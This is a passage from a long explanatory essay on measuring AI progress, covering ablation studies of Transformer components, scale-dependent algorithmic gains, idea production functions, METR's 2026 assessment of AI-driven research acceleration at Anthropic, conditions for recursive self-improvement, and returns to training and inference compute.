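The agreement was less reassuring than it seemed. The 2024 estimate treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, although some laboratories have better methods and data than others at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued in 2025 that correcting for such biases could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's review, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls the objection potentially devastating. The review also gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly gain.

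### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss, or how badly it predicts text.

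| Component | Older version | Newer version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model during training | SGD | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, which shapes each unit's output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
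| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Several | Several | Under 1.05-fold |

Reversing the changes to normalisation, word-order encoding, activation and schedule together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the results of separate tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern design than it did among the parts it was built for, which would make each replacement look more valuable than it was. Estimates that multiply separately measured gains will therefore tend to be too high.

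The small improvements also gave about the same gain at every scale tested. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and fitted a power law to the part of the loss that training can remove. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the version with the four older components. Because the exponents are nearly equal, the newer version saves nearly the same proportion of compute at any budget.

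### Two changes that grow with compute

The replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer behaved differently. An LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. If a Transformer trains with compute C_T, an LSTM needs compute C_L to reach the same loss, where

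C_L/C_T ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_T^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage for Transformers trained with about 10^15 operations and a 29-fold advantage at about 3 × 10^16.

The other change was in how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended putting most of any increase into model size, an approach known as Kaplan scaling after the paper's first author. With 100 times the compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, about tenfold each in this case, a rule named after its Chinchilla model.

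Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, rather than experiments, to calculate the gain from Chinchilla scaling. By their calculation, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at a budget of 10^20 operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. The gain therefore grows with the compute budget, even without any new invention.

The table shows their estimate of the total gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget. The last column gives each change's share of the doublings.

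| Change | Efficiency gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

"Other changes" includes an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The true gain may be larger, and it may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 operations, and the other a 7-fold gain at 10^22.

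### How far to trust the total

The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation to a 2023 compute budget tens of thousands of times larger than any of the training runs. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia GPUs. Over so large a gap, a small error in the exponents becomes a very large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

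The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have looked for the best settings for large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap.

The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported than the estimate of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, and other researchers had already found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling. The experiments do not show how much of the 22,000-fold estimate was real. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, smaller improvements that the experiments left out, or errors in either estimate.

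### Faster rates from recent models

Ho and colleagues' benchmark study from December 2025, introduced earlier for its capability scores, found a much faster rate. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

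The estimated yearly gain is very uncertain because k appears in an exponent. It is 5-fold with k from the first Llama models, 4-fold with k from Llama 2 and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold (no gain) and 50-fold. Tracking the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

The formula also assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve, so that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test this. If new methods raise k, as the Transformer seems to have done, then part of the measured rise in b comes from larger training runs. The 6-fold rate would then describe developers who were increasing their compute, and would be too high for those who weren't.

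Gundlach and colleagues' total works out at only about 2.1-fold a year, but it isn't directly comparable with Ho and colleagues' rate. Gundlach and colleagues' figure covers 2012 to 2023 and is based on the loss in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues' rate is based on more recent models' test scores, which also reflect better data and some later training. In a 2026 review meant to cover all training, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The interval is more informative than the guess because there is little public data on how much compute goes into the later stages.

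### How much of the progress is data

Many estimates of algorithmic progress include improvements in training data because published results don't separate the two. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that data accounts for most of the measured gain, although new training methods had begun to contribute more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effects of training recipes and data by training small models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, and the data from web pages popular on Reddit to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. For models trained with 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold, as measured by ten fairly easy tests.

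Recipes and filtering together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying their separate effects, and below the 2024 estimate of about 3-fold a year. Patel and Han think their models may have been too small to show the full value of some recipes, many of which were designed to keep very large training runs stable. Filtering, however, may help small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The 12-to-3.7 split could therefore be quite different at the scale of a leading laboratory.

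### Why one doubling time is misleading

If gains grow with scale, the rate of progress depends on the scale at which it is measured. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate between 2012 and 2023 is a doubling about every 11 months. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, they estimate a gain of about 20-fold over the same period, which is a doubling roughly every 30 months, slower than Moore's law.

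Forethought made a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of the same experiments. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for models that followed the growth in compute, and about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, so it is weak evidence of how fast efficiency would improve with that much compute from now on.

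The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers but discover nothing new. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would still appear to rise about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumption about mixture-of-experts models, their gain over ordinary Transformers would stay at twofold, a growth rate of zero. An exponential trend measured against an old method therefore does not show that researchers are still finding better ones.

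Developers with more compute benefit more from scale-dependent improvements. On the fitted curves, a developer with 100 times the compute of a rival gains about six times as much efficiency from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Developers with more compute also have an advantage in research, because a method that works well only in large runs may look unpromising in small tests, and only well-funded laboratories can afford to test it at scale.

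Scale-dependence also affects proposals to slow AI by capping the size of training runs. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, a developer under the cap could after two years match results that once took nine times the permitted compute. Forethought argues that a cap would remain more effective than this implies if most improvements help only in larger runs. But the evidence for scale-dependence comes mainly from pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and no one has published a comparable measurement of how those gains change with scale.

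## Comparing research effort with results

A technology can improve by the same percentage every year while each researcher achieves less and less, as long as research effort keeps growing. Chips are the best-documented example. Their density doubled about every two years for four decades, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. Anyone who extended the density curve into the future was also assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that chip makers would keep adding researchers at the same pace.

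### The idea production function

Economists express the relation between research and results as an idea production function:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors per square millimetre, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to extra research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how much harder a further 1% improvement becomes as the technology advances.

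In the original growth model of the economist Paul Romer, β is zero, so a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate for ever. If β is positive, research effort has to grow too. The required rate follows in three steps:

1. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and take logarithms: ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A.
2. Differentiate with respect to time. ln R changes at the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and ln A changes at g_A, so ln g_A changes at the rate λ·g_R − β·g_A.
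3. Growth is constant when this rate is zero, which means λ·g_R = β·g_A.

In steady growth, the technology therefore improves at the rate g_A = (λ/β) × g_R. If research effort grows more slowly than this requires, technological growth slows until the equation holds again. If effort stops growing, the technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### Eighteen times the researchers

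*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern in many industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For chips, it estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

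The two growth rates give the ratio of β to λ:

- Research effort: g_R = ln 18/43 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7% a year.
- Chip density: g_A = ln 2/2 ≈ 0.35, or 35% a year.
- Ratio: β/λ = g_R/g_A ≈ 0.19.

These are continuous rates, so 35% compounds to 41% over a full year. Steady growth determines only the ratio of β to λ, not the value of each exponent. If λ is 1, β is 0.19, but if researchers duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, β is only about 0.10.

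If λ is 1 and the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size, the equation implies that density growth would have fallen from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to nearly eight. Chips would have become about 1,100 times as dense over the period, instead of about 3 million times. Most of the exponential growth came from the growing research workforce, which had to double about every ten years.

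Other fields show a similar pattern. According to a 2025 essay on this research in the magazine Asterisk, yields of major US crops grew a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort on them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

Chips are an unusually good case by the measure that matters for steady growth, even though the 18-fold figure makes them look like an especially bad one. Each 1% of growth in research effort supported about 5% of growth in chip density, compared with only 0.2% to 0.3% of growth in crop yields. Chip research needed so many more people because density grew so much. Each percentage gain did not make the next one much harder.

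### Whether a later doubling is a bigger step

In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) objected to an early version of the chip finding, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors per chip as the first. He was hardly surprised that this took 25 times as many researchers, and he questioned why economists treat exponential growth as the normal case.

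The published figures can be used to compare percentage gains with absolute gains. For chips, the table assumes that density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014.

| | Chip density, 1971–2014 | Crop yields, 1969–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | up 18-fold | up 6- to 24-fold |
| Level of technology | up 3 million-fold | up 1.8-fold |
| Percentage gain per researcher | down 18-fold | down 6- to 24-fold |
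| Absolute gain per researcher | up about 165,000-fold | down 3- to 13-fold |

DeLong's point holds for chips, where the average researcher became vastly more productive as measured by transistors added per unit of area. It doesn't hold for crops, where the gain per researcher fell in both absolute and percentage terms.

The production function covers both cases. Multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain per year, δ × R^λ × A^(1−β). With λ set to 1, β is 0.19 for chips, so the exponent on A is 0.81. The same research effort therefore produces larger absolute gains as technology improves, though the gains grow less than in proportion to A. For crops, β is above 3, so the exponent is negative and even the absolute gains shrink as technology improves.

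Whether chip research became less productive depends on what an extra transistor is worth. If users benefit equally from each one, research has become more productive. If each doubling brings a similar benefit, as it roughly does when a capability score rises with the logarithm of compute, the relevant figure is the 18-fold decline measured by Bloom and colleagues. Forecasters also need their measure to judge whether the percentage growth can continue, because it shows how fast the research budget has to grow.

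### Counting patents instead of growth

Dividing growth by the number of researchers counts everything that happens between the laboratory and the final statistic as part of research. Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that keep developing better varieties that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or don't want to take the risk. Crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall, even though the researchers had done as well as ever.

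*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth, using the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average. A given percentage increase in a firm's research also brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. Firms whose patenting grew faster had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, the average firm's growth declined after allowing for its patenting.

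An earlier version of the study, which Asterisk describes in detail, found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the rise could be due to chance, but a fall as large as Bloom and colleagues' results imply is unlikely. The study also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter were breakthroughs by this measure. Firms' breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977.

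However, the amount of invention in a patent varies. Firms may file several narrow patents where they once filed a single broad one, and they sometimes patent to deter lawsuits rather than to protect a useful product. Patent offices and courts also change what they accept. Many valuable ideas are never patented, including most of the training methods that AI companies keep secret. The breakthrough measure deals with some of these problems, but similar wording in later patents may reflect fashion as well as influence.

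Stock prices give a less favourable result. When researchers estimate a patent's value from how much the firm's share price moves after the grant, they find that the average patent has become less valuable. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good inventions less than they used to, perhaps because less productive firms keep their customers. But the typical patent could equally have become less inventive, and share prices can't show which explanation is right.

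The patent evidence weakens the case that research productivity is declining across the economy more than it weakens the case for chips. Output per worker depends on whether good firms grow and whether customers adopt new products. The density of chips on sale measures invention much more directly, so slow adoption cannot easily explain why each doubling came to require 18 times as many researchers.

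### Growth by constant amounts

Thomas Philippon, another economist, has argued since 2022 that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year and never grew exponentially, so its percentage growth falls as its level rises. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that more workers and capital don't explain.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, restate the claim with new tests. The exponential model predicts that next year's expected increase in productivity is proportional to today's level, while the additive model predicts no such link. For the United States, their statistical method favours the additive model even when they give that model a low prior probability. They report that professional forecasts and productivity data from other countries also fit the additive model rather than the exponential one.

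The choice between a linear and an exponential model depends on what one assumes about errors. Suppose productivity rises from 100 to 200 in 50 years. After 25 years it would be 150 if it grew in constant steps and 141 if it grew by a constant percentage, a difference of 6%. If productivity strays from its trend by about 2% in a typical year and then returns, that difference is easy to see. But if each year's 2% shock is permanent, the shocks typically add up to about 10% after 25 years, and either model could produce the same record. The choice also depends on whether shocks grow with the level of productivity, because that affects how much weight the test gives to recent years.

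The choice of period matters at least as much. US productivity growth slowed about 50 years ago, so data that begin in the faster decades before then show falling percentages, as the additive model predicts. Over a century and a half, however, US output per person has grown about 2% a year, or nearly 20-fold in total. Constant steps over the same period would have meant growth of 12% in the first year and 0.6% in the last, which did not happen. Output per person also reflects investment and education, so this does not refute a claim about total factor productivity, but it suggests that the steps grew at some point. An additive model whose steps occasionally grow is hard to distinguish from an exponential one.

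Even if Philippon is right, research has become less productive. If 20 times the research effort produces steps of the same size, the absolute gain per researcher has fallen about 20-fold. DeLong's objection works well for chips but would not explain the slowdown in the economy as a whole.

### AI as a research input: Anthropic in 2026

In all these cases, research effort grew because firms and governments paid for more researchers. AI could also increase it by doing some of the research itself. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and gave the evaluation group METR access to internal data on its own research.

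METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff reviewed results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025.

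The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady progress appears as a straight line. The table combines figures from Lorica and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed relative to earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
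| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could read the public models alone as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but this reading no longer fits once the unreleased internal models are included.

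METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders have little way to check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR said it found no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence supports an acceleration fairly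 well, but readers have to take its cause largely on trust.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold,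 basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra works through the difference.

Effective compute grows both because developers use more chips and because their algorithms improve. If the number of chips keeps growing at the same rate, any acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms account for half of normal growth, they must improve three times as fast to double total growth. If they account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

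Algorithmic research itself needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

With no extra compute, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes 4 times. The labour required depends heavily on the exponent. If labour had an exponent of one-third, a 2.5-fold acceleration would need about 16 times the labour, and with two-thirds it would need about 4 times.

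Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so new ones become harder to find more quickly. Human staff numbers can't grow fast enough to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for today to about tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

Self-reports are weak evidence, however, and a more concrete measure suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. The models have improved since then, but if the true gain in labour is well below tenfold, either experimental compute matters less than Cotra assumes or AI has caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

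### From one estimate to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on METR's report more than on any other evidence when it shortened its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

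They now expect AI in 2027 that could replace an AI company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. More exactly, a company would prefer such AI to a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI to help them. Several methods lead to similar dates:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
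| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in labour exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods draw on much of the same information from one company. The February date also comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the group's model. When an event is that unlikely under a model, the model's assumptions may be wrong, and selecting the few runs that match the event would not correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecast also moved later when they required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

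Still, several of the methods do not assume that AI will speed up research any further. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's recent progress alone gives a date in 2027. The forecast depends more on whether AI has really improved that fast, and on how well progress on well-specified tasks carries over to research, than on runaway acceleration.

### What must hold for growth to accelerate by itself

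Faster progress can come from more staff, more chips or better AI assistance. It becomes self-sustaining only if improvements in AI would keep raising the growth rate with staff and chips held constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for this, and a simplified version follows from the idea production function.

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Suppose that a 1% improvement in A makes AI enough of a help to raise effective research effort by φ%. Then R = H × A^φ, where H is the effort that people and computers would supply at the starting level of AI. Putting this into the production function gives

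growth rate of A = δ × H^λ × A^(λφ − β)

With H fixed, growth accelerates if each improvement helps research more than it makes the next one harder to find, which means λφ > β, or (λ/β) × φ > 1. If the two effects are equal, growth is exponential, and if the help is smaller, growth slows.

The return to research, λ/β, is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that allow a rough calculation for AI. About a third of the cost of developing models went on staff, whose numbers grew two- to threefold a year. The stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If we assume that staff numbers grew 2.5-fold a year and that the rest of the cost was compute, which grew as fast as the stock of chips, research effort grew at a continuous rate of about 110% a year.

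| Technology | Growth of technology | Growth of research effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% a year | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4.5% to 7.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| AI algorithms, if efficiency triples each year | 110% | 110% | 1.0 |
| AI algorithms, if efficiency rises tenfold each year | 230% | 110% | 2.1 |

At a return of 1.0, a 1% improvement in algorithms would have to raise effective research effort by more than 1%, while at a return of 2.1, an increase of about 0.5% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much compute AI companies use to run AI systems as researchers, which is the largest gap in the data.

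Their own calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. In it, growth becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% a point would compound to make research about 3.3 times as productive within a year, and 15% would make it about seven times as productive.

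Cunningham and colleagues published that estimate in September, before METR's report, and thought the gain per point was rising. METR's result makes it more likely that the gain has moved closer to the threshold, but a doubled rate of progress does not prove that the gain has crossed it. Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing, and AI can raise the rate of progress once without continuing to raise it.

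The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. AI may write and test code quickly but still need people to choose promising experiments, or the experiments may need more chips than a company can buy. One estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. One attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

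Uneven improvement has a similar effect. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing to 55%, a gain of about 1.8-fold. Even eliminating its computing needs would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the computing.

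AI companies could relieve a shortage of compute by spending their growing revenue on more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, from better AI to higher sales to more compute, although supplying chips and power takes longer than writing code. The loop weakens if AI improves mainly at tasks that computers can easily check, such as optimising software, because most of the economy's work is harder to check. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on such tasks without a comparable increase in the economic value of their work.

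## Converting compute into AI capability

If a developer trains a language model with ten times the compute and changes nothing else, the model's error in predicting text falls by about 11%, according to the best-known scaling law. Other estimates suggest that its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by roughly 9 points and that it can complete tasks about four times as long. Whether AI gives poor returns to compute depends largely on which measure one uses.

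### Scaling laws

In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next word of a text, falls as a power of training compute, C:

loss = a × C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, an 11% fall. To halve the loss, a developer has to increase compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. With the exponents Forethought lists for parameters and text, halving it takes about 8,000 times as many parameters or 2,000 times as much text, provided no other input limits performance.

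The 2020 law, now mainly of historical interest, has no floor, so it implies that training could remove all of the loss. But no model can predict every word, because writers have a choice of what to say next. Later laws therefore apply the power law only to the part of the loss that training can remove. Forethought notes that DeepMind's Chinchilla results from 2022 bend away from a straight line even when both axes are logarithmic, and concludes that returns are worse than a power law. But a floor would produce the same bend, so the bend doesn't show that the reducible part of the loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts.

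The table compares the 2020 law with the exponents from the 2025 experiments on LSTMs and Transformers.

| Scaling law | Exponent | Loss remaining after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 (whole loss) | 0.050 | 89% | 1,000,000-fold |
| LSTM (reducible loss) | 0.067 | 86% | 31,000-fold |
| Modern Transformer (reducible loss) | 0.093 | 81% | 1,700-fold |

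Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and both come from models with at most 29 million parameters. Leading laboratories mostly keep their scaling laws secret. Returns still diminish sharply in every row, but the famous factor of a million is a poor guide to current models.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms only divide the compute needed by a constant and don't change how fast it rises. This was true of most of the improvements in the 2025 experiments, but the largest one, the switch to Transformers, raised the exponent.

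### What a small fall in error can bring

Ord puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 operations, about a 70-fold increase each time. Under the 2020 scaling law, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%, yet each model was obviously more capable than the one before. Ord considers it inefficient to need 70 times the resources for a visible improvement. One could equally conclude that loss is a poor measure of what a model can do.

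Loss is a model's average prediction error over all the words in a text, and many of them are easy to guess from grammar or the preceding phrase. A model that learns arithmetic may get better at predicting only a tiny fraction of words, so its loss hardly changes.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps will complete the task about once in 23,000 attempts. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it will succeed 37% of the time. Real systems can detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the jump is usually smaller. But a benchmark that counts only finished tasks could still show almost no progress for years and then a great deal.

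### Compute spent on answers

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by using more inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Users or developers have to pay for inference each time, whereas training is a one-time cost.

OpenAI's chart for its o1 model shows how quickly this cost can rise. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute increased 100-fold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the cost axis, so the table assumes that 20% accuracy costs $1 a question.

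| Accuracy | Cost per question | Average cost of each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | – |
| 50% | $10 | $0.30 |
| 80% | $100 | $3.00 |

These three points lie on a straight line when cost is plotted on a logarithmic axis, even though each percentage point costs ten times as much in the second half as in the first. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, argues that such charts make disappointing returns look like healthy progress.

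Ord compares o1 with brute force, citing an experiment in which researchers ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The results also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% accuracy. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis can't show this, because brute force produces nearly the same shape.

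The same problem affects comparisons between models. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1, which had been released months earlier. But the best o3 result used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. OpenAI had also trained that version of o3 specifically for the benchmark. Since the two models never ran at the same cost, much of the improvement could have come from spending more to run o3.

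A fair comparison requires each model's results over the same range of compute. If the new model's line is the old one shifted to the left, the new model reaches the same accuracy with a fixed fraction of the compute. A steeper line is more valuable, because each further gain then needs a smaller multiple of the compute. Chess programs improved in this way when programmers made them skip moves that couldn't affect the result. The compute needed to look further ahead still grew exponentially, but with half the exponent. A higher plateau is also an advance, because the new model can solve problems that the old one couldn't solve with any amount of compute.

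More training compute can replace some inference compute, and vice versa. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, estimates that a model trained with one-tenth of another model's compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match it. If costs are proportional to compute, training the smaller model saves money only when the larger model's total inference bill is below about 4% of its training bill. This approach would therefore suit a research project with few users much better than a popular chatbot. It also works less well for long, hard tasks, because larger models gain more from each extra word of reasoning on them.

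Reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason through practice, may give even lower returns than inference. Ord notes that on OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much of this training raised o1's accuracy only from 33% to 66%, about half the gain from 100 times the inference. At that rate, matching the inference gain would take 10,000 times the training. Epoch AI doubts the estimate because it rests on a few points from a chart without compute figures. In smaller experiments elsewhere, a better training method made performance rise more than twice as steeply with added training.

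### How fast the costs fall

Epoch AI also objects that the cost of a given result soon falls. In April 2025, a model had to output about 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

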